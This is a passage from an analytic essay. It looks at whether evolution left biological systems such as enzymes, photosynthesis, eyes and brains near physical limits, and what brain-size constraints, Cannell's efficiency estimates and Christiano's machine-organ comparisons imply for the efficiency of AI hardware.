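A very small benefit may not spread, because luck also affects how many offspring an animal leaves. This luck makes genes more or less common at random, which biologists call genetic drift. Drift is stronger in small populations, just as the share of heads tends to stray further from half in ten coin tosses than in ten thousand. Its strength depends on the effective population size, N, which is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift. For humans N is only about 10,000, because our ancestors were few for a long time.

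The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the chance that a new mutation eventually spreads to everyone. If each copy gives its carrier a fractional advantage s, the chance is about

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

In a population of N individuals, a new mutation with no effect has a 1/(2N) chance of spreading to the whole population, or one in 20,000 when N is 10,000. In a population of that size, a mutation with an advantage of one in a million is only 1.02 times as likely to spread as a neutral one, so its fate is almost pure luck. A mutation that does equally slight harm is almost as likely to spread. An advantage of one in a thousand makes a mutation 40 times as likely to spread as a neutral one. Selection starts to outweigh luck when the advantage is around 1/N, so in a population of 100 million, even a one-in-a-million advantage makes a mutation 400 times as likely to spread as a neutral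 one.

Large advantages are often lost too, and they take a long time to spread. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a mutation with a 3% advantage. It has a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, and in a population of 100,000 this takes about 768 generations. In humans, that would be roughly 19,000 years. (The supplement gives 2,763 generations for a population of a million, but the same formula gives 921. The higher figure is correct for an advantage of 1%.)

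The biologist Michael Lynch used drift to explain why organisms don't copy their DNA more accurately. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection favors more accurate copying, but only while the advantage is large enough to outweigh drift. Suppose new mutations reduce each generation's fitness by 0.1% in total (an invented figure), and a gene variant makes copying 5% more accurate. In a sexual species, the variant's advantage is roughly the harm it prevents in one generation, because after that most of the mutations it prevented would have been separated from it anyway. That advantage is 5% of 0.1%, or one in 20,000. This is half of 1/N for humans, so selection hardly favors the variant. In a species with N of 100 million, selection would continue to favor such variants until the harm was thousands of times smaller. Lynch called the point where selection stops improving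 accuracy the drift barrier.

The theory predicts that species with larger populations copy their DNA more accurately, and they do. Humans make about one error per 80 million letters of DNA per generation. According to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, rates differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000 between vertebrates and single-celled organisms with huge populations. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) reports the same pattern in 14 species for another type of error, in which letters are added or lost. Error rates can also change quickly. In experiments described in *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, bacteria that had lost one of their main repair systems soon evolved lower error rates by other means. This suggests that cells have unused ways to improve accuracy, though it doesn't prove that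 a healthy bacterium could become much more accurate.

Humans and microbes also differ in ways other than population size. A father's sperm come from a line of cells that has divided perhaps a few hundred times since he was conceived, while a yeast cell's generation is a single division, so humans have more chances for error per generation. Accurate copying also takes energy. It is unclear how much the drift barrier explains among mammals, whose population sizes differ less. The broad pattern still fits the theory well, and it means that a large animal can stay measurably worse than a microbe at copying DNA accurately, even though accuracy matters to both.

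### What photosynthesis inherited

Selection works on mutations of existing designs, and every step has to be useful, or at least harmless, when it happens. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement gives the example of the nerve that controls a giraffe's voice box, which runs about fifteen feet down the neck, around the main artery from the heart and back up again. The same route was direct in fish. Rerouting the nerve would take several changes that are useless on their own. If five genes are each present in 10% of a population, only one animal in 100,000 has all five, so a combination that helps only when complete can hardly spread.

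The giraffe probably loses little from its long nerve, but plants lose a lot of energy in photosynthesis. In 2008 Xin-Guang Zhu, Stephen Long and Donald Ort calculated the highest efficiency a crop could reach with its existing machinery, at 30 °C and the carbon dioxide level of the time. The table shows how much of the energy in sunlight remains after each stage.

| Stage | C3 plants (wheat, rice) | C4 plants (maize, sugarcane) |
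|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the plant | 100% | 100% |
| Light in the colors that plants use | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Absorbed for photosynthesis | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| After chlorophyll sheds the extra energy of blue light | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Stored in sugar | 12.6% | 8.5% |
| After photorespiration | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| After the plant's own respiration | 4.6% | 6.0% |

Turning absorbed light into sugar takes eight photons per molecule of carbon dioxide, because two sets of machinery work in series and each needs four. A mole of photons (6 × 10²³) carries 176 kilojoules once chlorophyll has shed the excess energy, so eight moles carry 1,408. The sugar made from a mole of carbon dioxide stores about 480 kilojoules, or 34% of that. In C4 plants, the carbon dioxide pump raises the requirement to about twelve photons, which lowers the efficiency to 23%. These plants still benefit from the pump in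 warm places, because it avoids nearly all photorespiration.

Real crops fall well short of the design limits of 4.6% (C3) and 6% (C4). The best crops in Zhu, Long and Ort's review reached about 2.4% (C3) and 3.7% (C4) over a whole growing season. Leaves in full sun absorb more light than they can use, shaded leaves get too little, and for part of the season there are few leaves.

Photorespiration uses up about half the energy a C3 plant has stored, because Rubisco evolved when the air contained very little oxygen. Around three billion years ago, the air had at least a hundred times as much carbon dioxide as now and at most a thousandth as much oxygen, so even an inaccurate Rubisco would hardly ever have picked up oxygen. By the time photosynthesis had filled the air with oxygen, plants and their ancestors depended completely on Rubisco, and no sequence of small changes led to a different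 enzyme. Instead, plants make so much Rubisco that it can be up to about half of the soluble protein in a leaf, and C4 plants evolved their carbon dioxide pump separately more than 60 times.

Genetic engineers can make several changes at once, so they can test directly how much the inherited design matters. When the enzyme Rubisco binds oxygen instead of carbon dioxide, a plant normally recovers carbon through a long series of reactions spread over three compartments of the cell. In 2019, researchers in Illinois reported using genes from pumpkin and a green alga to give tobacco a shortcut that stays inside the chloroplast. They also partly blocked the old route. In field trials, the best plants produced over 40% more biomass. Potatoes with a similar shortcut produced about 30% more tubers during the 2022 season, which had heat waves.

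Another group of changes helps leaves adjust faster to shade. In strong sun, leaves protect themselves by turning excess light into heat, and they take many minutes to stop after a cloud covers the sun. Tobacco engineered to stop sooner produced about 15% more biomass, and soybeans engineered the same way yielded about 25% more seed in their first year of trials. The soybeans showed no clear gain the next year, when a storm flattened them. Some crop scientists object that small plots exaggerate such gains, and farmers have not yet confirmed them at scale.

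The shortcut fits the explanation from inherited design well, because it needed several foreign genes, each useless on its own. Slow recovery from bright light may instead be a trade-off. A wild plant might need the extra protection in a drought or cold spell, while a crop gets water and fertilizer.

### Spare capacity

An organ can also look inefficient because an animal rarely uses all of it. In 1981 Richard Taylor and Ewald Weibel proposed that animals build no more of any structure than they need at peak load, an idea they called symmorphosis. They and their colleagues tested this on the path oxygen takes from the lungs to the muscles. They ran animals on treadmills until their oxygen use stopped rising, then measured their organs. Athletic animals such as dogs and horses can use far more oxygen per kilogram than goats and cattle. The number of mitochondria, the structures in muscle cells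 that consume oxygen, rose nearly in proportion to this maximum. Lung capacity matched it less closely, and the lungs of goats and cattle could have taken in about twice as much oxygen as the animals ever used.

Engineers define a structure's safety factor as the load that breaks it divided by the largest load it normally carries. The safety factor is about 3 for an elephant's leg bones, 5 for a galloping horse's and 6 for a goose's wing bones. It is only about 1.5 for a spider's dragline, the thread it hangs from. Steel buildings have a safety factor of about 2, and the cables of fast passenger elevators have one of nearly 12.

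Selection should produce a safety factor well above 1 when loads vary and failure is fatal. As an invented example, suppose that a bone with a safety factor of 1 is certain to break at some point, and that each increase of 1 in the factor cuts the lifetime chance of a fatal break to a tenth. Growing and carrying the extra bone for each increase also reduces the animal's number of offspring by 1%. The best safety factor is then 3.4, which leaves a 0.4% chance of a fatal break. If the reduction is 3% instead, the best factor falls only to 2.9. Someone who measured only the ordinary load would conclude that most of the bone was wasted.

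Taylor and Weibel's idea therefore works better if "peak load" includes rare emergencies. But this makes it harder to test, because the loads a wild goat faces in an emergency are hard to measure. Lungs may also have spare capacity because they can't grow much in an adult, while muscles can add mitochondria within weeks of training.

### Parts that nearly reach their limits

Some parts of living things do come close to physical limits. *How far can you go?* lists a few enzymes that work about as fast as molecules can reach them. One is acetylcholinesterase, which clears the chemical signal between a nerve and a muscle so that the next signal can pass. Another is carbonic anhydrase, which helps blood carry carbon dioxide and can convert around a million molecules a second. The reactions are simple, and any delay in them would slow the whole animal down.

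A photon is the smallest possible amount of light, and the rod cells we use to see in the dark respond to single photons. Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne showed this indirectly in 1942. They flashed faint green light at people who had been sitting in the dark, and found that they usually noticed a flash when 54 to 148 photons reached the eye. They estimated that the retina absorbed only 5 to 14 of those photons, across an area with about 500 rods. Two photons would rarely hit the same rod, so a single photon must be enough to trigger a rod. Later researchers recorded the electrical response of single rods to single photons.

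The rods also produce few false signals. Heat occasionally triggers one of a rod's light-sensitive molecules in the dark, and the rod can't distinguish this from absorbing a photon. Such false signals occur about once every 160 seconds in a monkey's rod, which contains around 100 million of these molecules, so each molecule produces one about every 500 years. The eye as a whole does much worse than its rods. In Hecht's experiment, it lost about 90% of the photons because some were reflected or absorbed on the way to the retina and others passed through it without being caught. Whether human vision is near the limit therefore depends on whether one counts photons at the rod or at the front of the eye.

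Photosynthesis is also efficient at one step but not overall. Under good conditions, nearly every photon that chlorophyll absorbs in dim light moves an electron, but the whole plant stores only a few percent of the energy in sunlight. ATP synthase, a rotating molecule that makes the fuel most cells run on, can convert nearly all the energy supplied to it when it turns slowly against a load. It wastes more when it works fast, like the heat engines in *Efficiency at maximum power of low dissipation Carnot engines*.

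### Using evolution as evidence of a limit

People often argue that a biological trait must be close to the best possible because evolution has had so long to optimize it. This argument is strongest for small changes. If a trait has long mattered in a large population, a single mutation that improved it without doing harm elsewhere in the organism would probably have spread already. Consistent with this, almost none of the 8,760 mutations in Prywes and colleagues' experiment improved the enzyme.

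The argument weakens when conditions change. Hoffmann and colleagues tested single mutations of their bacterial Rubisco inside a different microbe, one that releases oxygen as it grows. About 8% of the mutations helped, compared with fewer than 0.14% in Prywes and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is not fair, because Hoffmann and colleagues had picked the positions where mutations were most likely to help, but an enzyme in a new environment should have more room to improve. The same applies to crops, because a field with fertilizer and no competing weeds is a new environment for a plant.

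The argument doesn't rule out a better design that requires many changes at once or uses materials that cells can't make. But claims about how far organisms are from physical limits can also go too far. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their supplement that organisms are "nowhere near the theoretical limits of energy efficiency and material strength". This is true of strength, since bone is much weaker than diamond, and of the energy efficiency of a whole plant, but not of ATP synthase, which they themselves describe as extremely efficient.

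A large gap may also be hard to close. Biologists have known for decades that Rubisco is slow, but have had little success in speeding it up. So far, the larger gains in crops have come from changing the processes around Rubisco rather than the enzyme itself.

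## What limited the human brain

Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size between about three million and 300,000 years ago, and they have hardly grown since. Biologists have proposed several explanations for this plateau: the extra food a larger brain needs, the slowness of nerve signals, the space that wiring takes up, noise in very small cells, and the difficulty of giving birth. People who expect AI to stop improving near the human level sometimes cite these limits, so it matters which of them would also apply to a data center.

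### The brain's energy budget

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, or 410 kilocalories a day. It makes up 2% of the body's weight but accounts for 20% of the body's energy use at rest. In newborns the share is 65%, according to Douglas Fox's *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011). The brain uses only 5% more energy during demanding tasks than at rest, according to a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, described in Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think?* (2025). An animal with a large brain therefore has to keep supplying it with energy even when it has no problem to solve.

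Most of the brain's energy goes to sending signals. A neuron receives signals from other neurons at contact points called synapses. If the combined signal is strong enough, the neuron sends an electrical pulse along a thin fiber, the axon, to other neurons. Each pulse lets charged atoms (ions) through the axon's membrane, and molecular pumps then use energy to push them back. Fox puts communication at 80% of the energy used by the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* defines computation more narrowly and estimates that the cortex uses 3.5 watts for long-distance communication and 0.1 watts for computation.

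### Food

A larger brain needs more food. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20 to 40 billion neurons, which use about 9% of their energy, and they may have to forage for up to eight hours a day. Humans have 86 billion. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel believes that our ancestors could feed so many neurons only because they learned to cook, which makes food easier to digest. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a later version of Fox's article, she dates cooking to about 1.5 million years ago, around the time brains grew from perhaps 40 billion neurons to 60 billion.

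The amount of energy neurons use is well established, but the link to cooking is less certain. The oldest widely accepted traces of fire in a cave are about a million years old, and signs of regular use become common only around 400,000 years ago. Meat, marrow and pounded roots could also have supplied the extra energy.

Food is no longer scarce for most people. A little over 100 grams of uncooked rice has enough energy to run a second brain for a day. But natural selection has had little time to respond, since farming is only about 12,000 years old and even a clearly helpful mutation can take longer than that to spread.

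### Signal speed and wiring

In an axon without insulation, the speed of a pulse grows with the square root of the axon's width. Doubling the width doubles the energy used but makes the pulse only about 40% faster, according to the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian. Doubling the speed therefore takes four times the width and energy, and sixteen times the volume. Many long axons are insulated with a fatty coating called myelin, which makes speed roughly proportional to width, but doubling the speed still takes about four times the volume.

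Signals between the two halves of the human brain take from a few milliseconds, in thick fibers that serve movement, to more than 15 milliseconds, in thin fibers near the front (Werbos and Wack, 2026, *Beyond scaling*). If a brain doubled in every dimension but kept the same kinds of fibers, these delays would double.

It is harder to show that delays limit intelligence. In a 2009 study of 29 people, those with the fastest communication between brain areas had the best working memory. Brain scans have also linked higher IQ to more direct paths between areas. These are correlations, and people with fast connections may differ in other ways.

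Wiring also takes up space. If every neuron were connected to every other, doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the number of connections. Large brains avoid this by grouping neurons into specialized areas with few long connections between them. Even so, white matter (mostly long axons) grows faster than gray matter (mostly cell bodies and synapses). Across 59 mammal species, white matter volume scales as gray matter volume to the power 1.23, so ten times as much gray matter comes with seventeen times as much white. The volume of white matter is less than 7% that of gray matter in the smallest insect-eating mammals and almost 80% in whales and elephants.

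Karbowski (2003) concluded in *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* that large brains probably give up some computing power to save space and energy. Primates lose less computing power than most mammals because their neurons stay small even in larger brains. By Fox's figures, a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms instead of 1.4.

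But wiring doesn't prevent brains from growing larger than ours. An elephant's brain weighs about five kilograms, and a pilot whale has roughly 37 billion neurons in its cortex, compared with our 16 billion. Neither animal seems more intelligent than we are, so more neurons alone may not add much intelligence. Among people, too, the correlation between brain volume and IQ is only about 0.2 to 0.3.

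### Noise in small cells

Thinner axons would be one way around the wiring problem, but axons carry pulses by means of ion channels, protein valves that heat can open at random. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin points out that a stiffer channel would open by accident less often but take more energy to open on purpose. Neurons instead use large numbers of easily opened channels, so that the errors mostly cancel. However, noise falls only with the square root of the number of channels. *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function* explains that to double its signal-to-noise ratio, a neuron needs four times as many channels, plus the pumps and energy to support them.

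A very thin axon has so few ion channels that a single one opening by accident can set off a false pulse. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) found in simulations that axons more than 500 nanometers wide are reliable. Laughlin told Fox that axons 150 to 200 nanometers wide became "impossibly noisy". The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

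Cell bodies can't shrink indefinitely either. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* calculates that cell bodies less than 5 micrometers across would fire by accident more than ten times a second and would be too small to hold enough mitochondria to power the pulses.

Of the constraints so far, this is the closest to a true design limit. It follows from heat and the size of ion channels, and the thinnest axons in real brains are about as thin as the simulations allow. But the exact rates of false pulses come from models, and such thin axons are very hard to record from. Six false pulses a second seems too many to be typical, since most neurons in the cortex fire only about once a second. The limit also restricts only how thin an axon can be, not how many a brain can have.

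### Childbirth

In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn proposed that walking upright had narrowed the human pelvis while brains were getting larger, so babies had to be born early, while their heads could still fit. A human newborn's brain is less than 30% of its adult size, compared with about 40% for a chimpanzee's.

Holly Dunsworth, Anna Warrener and colleagues argued in 2012 that the mother's metabolism, rather than the width of her pelvis, determines when a baby is born. Late in pregnancy a woman uses energy at about twice her resting rate, close to the most that people can sustain for months, and the fetus needs more every week. They calculated that a baby whose brain was as developed as a newborn chimpanzee's would need a pelvis only about three centimeters wider. Warrener later found that women with wider hips don't use more energy when they walk, which removes one reason for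 the pelvis to stay narrow. There may be other reasons, such as the need to support the organs above it. A baby can still get stuck during birth, and without surgery this often kills the mother or the child.

Neither explanation puts a firm limit on the adult brain, because most of its growth happens after birth. The brain could get larger by growing for more years, but parents would have to feed and protect a helpless child for longer.

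### Is neural intelligence near its limit?

Fox combined several of these constraints into an argument that physics may prevent the human brain from becoming much more powerful. A bigger brain has longer delays, faster axons take up more space and energy, and smaller neurons are noisier. He also cited the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth, who says that circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation have "the same basic arrangement" in honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals, even though their brains look very different. When evolution reaches the same solution repeatedly, there may be little left to improve.

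The scientists Fox interviewed reached more cautious conclusions than he did. Laughlin doubted that brains have a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He and Balasubramanian both expected diminishing returns instead. So the brain probably stopped growing at an optimum size, beyond which another billion neurons would have left humans with less food or fewer surviving children. The optimum would be different in a different environment.

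Roth's argument also covers only brains made of neurons. Fox himself notes that engineers, unlike evolution, can start from scratch. He warned that once transistors shrank to about 10 nanometers, a single misplaced boron atom could make one behave unpredictably. Chipmakers have since reduced that problem by changing the transistor's shape so that the part that switches needs almost no boron.

Another reply is that civilization appeared soon after our ancestors became capable of it, at least by the standards of evolution. A commenter on Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* concluded that we are the "dumbest species possible" that can still accumulate technology. If so, human intelligence is near the minimum needed for civilization, and there is no particular reason for the maximum to be close to that. The same commenter cited the mathematician John von Neumann as proof that a human brain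 can be orders of magnitude more productive without using much more energy. Cannell disagreed, and productivity is a poor measure here, since a small difference in ability can decide who proves a theorem first. Still, differences between people with similar brains suggest that size and energy use aren't the only limits on a typical brain.

### Cannell's calculation

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell, an engineer, argued that the brain uses nearly as little energy as physics allows for its size and the work it does. If he is right, computer hardware that matches the brain's efficiency will have little room left to improve, which makes AI less likely to advance suddenly.

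He estimated the brain's minimum power in two parts. For the wiring, he divided every axon and dendrite (the branches that receive signals) into pieces one nanometer long. He assumed that moving a bit through each piece costs at least the energy of one electron at one volt, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or a tenth of that if some errors are acceptable. The brain has roughly a billion meters of wiring, or 10¹⁸ nanometers, which carries about 10 bits a second. The minimum is therefore about

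10 × 10¹⁸ × 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1.6 watts

or 0.16 watts with the lower figure. Cannell rounds these to 1 and 0.1.

For the synapses, Cannell assumes that each signal acts like a multiplication with 8-bit precision, which means distinguishing 256 levels. The square-root rule for noise applies here too, so this takes roughly 256², or 65,000, electric charges. He uses 100,000, at a tenth of an electron-volt each. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals a second, the minimum is again about 0.1 to 1 watt. The combined minimum for the two parts is 0.2–2 watts. He takes the brain's actual use as 10 watts, which would be 5 to 50 times that minimum.

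The synapse figure depends heavily on the precision assumed. Cannell cites 5 bits as the measured average in one part of the brain. At that precision, about 1,000 charges would be enough, and the minimum energy would fall by a factor of about 100. But he argues that the most precise synapses account for most of the energy. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* compares the computation in neurons with an ideal computer and finds a gap of 10⁸.

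Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell replied in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that only a computer that never erases information could close such a gap, and that it would have to be much larger, slower or more fragile. He claimed that the brain is near a trade-off frontier for ordinary computers. This conflicts less with Yudkowsky's estimate than it seems to, because Cannell was measuring the distance to a design limit, not to the theoretical limit Yudkowsky used.

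### Objections to the physics

In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel organized a prize for checking Cannell's claims. Most of the criticism concerned the minimum energy that Cannell said was needed per nanometer of wire. The physicist Steven Byrnes, one of four winners, argued in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that physics sets no such minimum. When the voltage rises at one end of a short wire on a chip, it rises along the whole wire almost at once. The wire doesn't copy a bit from each piece to the next, so it has no bits to erase.

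According to Byrnes, chips lose so much energy in their wires because transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably. The wires alone could carry a signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Losses grow with the square of the voltage, so chips lose about 500,000 times more energy in their wires than they need to. Byrnes thinks switches that work at such low voltages are possible, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

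Another entrant found a counterexample in an ordinary coaxial cable, and Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* gives the calculation. If one watt goes into 100 meters of the cable, 0.9 watts turns to heat, and Shannon's formula allows about 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit per millimeter, less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum. The cable is almost three centimeters thick, too thick to wire a chip, but Cannell's minimum was supposed to be a law of physics, which should apply to cables of any thickness.

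Gietelink Oldenziel had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's ideas to give a talk on them. After the contest he became much more skeptical and called the wire model "likely invalid", though he still found many of Cannell's points about trade-offs sensible. His revised view seems about right. The objections show that Cannell has not found the minimum energy for wires in general, but not that a brain built from axons could use far less energy, because an axon, unlike a metal wire, has to move ions through its membrane all along its length.

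Cannell's argument about heat has a similar weakness. He calculated that a brain a tenth as wide that used the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin, but he assumed it could lose heat only by radiation from its surface. Real brains rely on blood for cooling, and the blood leaves only a few tenths of a degree warmer than it enters. A commenter calculated that fast-flowing water in pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square meters could carry away 400 megawatts.

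### Twenty watts and a megawatt

Even if Cannell were right about the brain's efficiency, the brain would still be limited to 20 watts. He estimated that about 1,000 graphics chips from 2021, drawing a megawatt in total, could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network at human speed, if anyone knew the right algorithms. Each copy would use a kilowatt, 100 times his figure for a brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each copy would cost about $880 a year, far less than a worker's salary in a rich country.

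More power could also make a machine faster. By Cannell's own figures, a machine as efficient as the brain but a thousand times as fast would use 10 kilowatts, or about a dollar of electricity an hour. A company could easily pay that, but no animal could eat enough to supply 10 kilowatts. Cannell presents this power requirement as an explanation of why brains are slow, and it is a good one.

Energy would still limit how many such machines could run. A comment in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* considers AIs that use 20 kilowatts each. The world's entire power supply, which the comment puts at just under five terawatts, could run fewer than 250 million of them. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) argues that a superintelligence built with present-day chips would need more energy than civilization can supply. That conclusion depends on how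 much computing a superintelligence needs, which nobody knows. The paper itself warns that comparing brains with computers in operations per second may be a "mismeasurement".

### Which constraints apply to a data center

| Constraint | In the brain | In a data center | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | about 20 watts, from food | up to hundreds of megawatts, from the grid | as a price and a supply limit |
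| Heat | blood carries it away | up to 700 watts from one H100 chip | yes |
| Signal delay | up to 15 milliseconds or more between halves | 0.5 microseconds over 100 meters | yes |
| Cost of communication | about 35 times that of computation in the cortex | far more than arithmetic | yes |
| Noise | limits how thin axons can be | limits how low voltages can go | yes |
| Skull and pelvis | limit the size of a newborn's head | none | no |
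| Mother's metabolism | may limit growth before birth | none | no |
| Time spent finding food | up to eight hours a day for great apes | none | no |

Delay is a bigger problem for a data center than the table suggests. Light takes half a microsecond to cross 100 meters of optical fiber, and an H100's clock ticks about 900 times in that time. A neuron can fire at most about 15 times in the 15 milliseconds a signal can take to cross the brain. Relative to the speed of its parts, the data center is therefore much more spread out than the brain. Its designers keep most communication local, as it is in large brains.

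Moving data also takes a great deal of energy. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory uses about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. (The ratio for the H100 was only about 500 because it counted everything the chip does for each operation, and a bare addition is far cheaper.)

Heat limits how densely engineers can pack chips, but they can spread the chips over a larger building if they accept that signals will take longer to travel between them. Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it, so a company that can afford the chips may find it harder to find a site where the grid can supply enough power than to pay for the electricity.

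## What birds and aircraft show about copying nature

A data center is free of several of the brain's constraints, but its designers have copied the brain only loosely. Aircraft resemble birds about as loosely, and people who disagree about AI cite aircraft to support different claims.

Birds show that something heavier than air can fly, just as brains show that a physical object can be intelligent. But engineers can infer little from either about when they will manage the same thing. William Thomson, who worked out the best thickness for a cable, wrote in 1896 that he had no faith in any kind of flight except ballooning. An aeroplane flew within seven years, though someone who had written the same in 1500 would have been right for four centuries.

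Aircraft also show that a machine can do what an animal does without working the same way. A bird's wing both holds the bird up and drives it forward. In 1799 George Cayley sketched a craft with a fixed wing for lift and a separate device for thrust, and nearly every airplane since has followed that plan. Inventors still learned from birds. Otto Lilienthal based his gliders' curved wings on his studies of storks. Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards twist their wingtips to keep their balance, so the Wright brothers used cables to twist the wings of their gliders.

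A third claim is that machines beat animals on some measures and lose on others. A 747 can carry 360 people across an ocean, but it can't land on a branch, find its own fuel or reproduce. People can usually find one measure that puts machines ahead of nature and another that puts them behind, so comparisons that cover several are more useful.

### Machines and organs

Around 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared a range of machines with the living things that do the same job. These are his summary figures, which he gave in powers of ten:

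| Machine | Living counterpart | Measure | Machine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | kidney | energy used | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | heart | energy used | 10–100 times worse |
| Solar panel | leaf | share of sunlight converted | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | fast-growing water plant | time to repay the energy spent making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Plant that turns electricity into liquid fuel | liver, storing fat | time to repay the energy spent making it | 100 times worse |
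| V100 computer chip | brain | operations per joule | 10–100 times worse |
| V100 computer chip | brain | energy spent making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Camera sensor | eye | performance for a given power | 1,000–10,000 times worse |
| Machines that move | animals | energy used | 100 times worse |

Christiano concluded that machines typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their living counterparts for the same performance, and that manufacturing costs put them behind by a further factor of 100 to 10,000. He had expected the gap to be larger and less consistent.

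The methods are very rough, as he said himself. For dialysis, he took a machine that draws 2–3 kilowatts for ten hours a week, or about 170 watts on average. He guessed that kidneys use half a watt because they make up about 0.5% of the body's weight. But kidneys work unusually hard for their size and use about 6 watts, which would make the machine only about 30 times less efficient. Dialysis, though, does only 10–15% of the filtering that healthy kidneys do, and correcting for that brings the gap back to a few hundred times, so his two errors roughly cancel.

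The solar figures are more reliable. A mainstream silicon panel converts six to ten times as much of the sunlight it receives as the best crops store over a season, though it is much heavier. Christiano estimated that a panel weighs about 50 times as much as rice leaves of the same area, but he assumed a standard 60-cell panel covers ten square meters, when its cells cover about 1.5. The correct factor is around 350.

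His figures for the eye come from comparing it with a 2003 camera sensor, which used about ten times as much power, responded a tenth as fast and was a hundredth as precise. Multiplying these differences gives the eye a 10,000-fold advantage. He reduced this somewhat because the eye doesn't achieve its best sharpness, speed and sensitivity all at once.

To estimate the energy needed to make a machine, Christiano divided its price by 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. This greatly overestimates the energy when most of the price pays for design and profit. By his method, a B200 chip that sells for perhaps $35,000 would take 700,000 kilowatt-hours to make. An audit commissioned by NVIDIA found that making a board with eight of these chips emits 2,274 kilograms of carbon dioxide, or 284 per chip. If all of that came from electricity on a grid like Taiwan's, which emits about half a kilogram per kilowatt-hour,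 each chip took about 570 kilowatt-hours. A brain's tissue contains about 2 kilowatt-hours. The chip is therefore a few hundred times worse than a brain, not 10,000 times.

Another study suggests that price is a poor guide to energy. Buying an H100 costs about ten times as much as powering it for five years. Yet in *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) took apart an earlier chip, the A100, and calculated that running the chips caused about 96% of the climate impact of training the language model BLOOM, while making them caused very little.

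Part of the consistency that surprised Christiano may come from how he chose his examples. He could only compare organs that somebody had tried to replace. Nobody builds a machine that would be 100,000 times worse than the organ, so gaps that large are missing from his table. He left out most of the liver's functions because they are too poorly understood to copy, and noted that investors avoid prosthetics that would be too inefficient to use. The typical gap across everything that has evolved could be much larger.

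### Chips and brains since 2017

Christiano credited the V100, released in 2017, with 50 trillion operations a second on 300 watts, and the brain with perhaps 1,000 trillion on 20 watts, which makes the brain 300 times as efficient. He then lowered his estimate of the gap to a factor of between 10 and 100, because the V100 moves more data per operation than simulating a brain would probably require, it uses 16-bit numbers where 8 bits would probably do, and his figure for the brain was at the high end of his range.

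The newest chip in the table below is Rubin, which NVIDIA was producing in volume in 2026. It draws about 1.8 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. The H100 figure comes from *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's progress and resources. The last column uses Christiano's figure for the brain, 50 trillion operations per joule.

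| Hardware | Bits per number | Trillion operations per joule | Brain's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017), Christiano's figure | 16 | 0.17 | 300 times |
| H100 (2022) | 16 | 1.4 | 35 times |
| Rubin (2026) | 16 | 2.2 | 23 times |
| Rubin (2026) | 8 | 9.7 | 5 times |
| Rubin (2026) | 4 | 19 | 2.6 times |
| 100-megawatt data center of Rubin chips | 8 | 7.0 | 7 times |

The newer chips' figures are for peak speed, and real programs often reach less than half of that. Christiano's figure for the V100 was already less than half its peak, so the newer chips probably look two or three times better than they are. Much of the recent gain also comes from using fewer bits per number. With 16-bit numbers, Rubin is no more efficient than the B200 of 2024. Developers can't keep halving the number of bits for long, because it is already down to four.

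The brain's side of the comparison is far less certain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second would be enough. He thought 10¹⁵, the same as Christiano's figure, was more likely than not to suffice. The data center in the last row is already 14 times as efficient as a brain if 10¹³ is enough, but the brain is about 700 times as efficient if it takes 10¹⁷. Carlsmith also warned that memory and communication often limit computers more than arithmetic does, and that the right software might be very hard to create.

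For most purposes the gap hardly matters. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the data center would need about 140 watts to match one brain, and that electricity costs about a cent and a half an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Albatrosses, airliners and a solar plane

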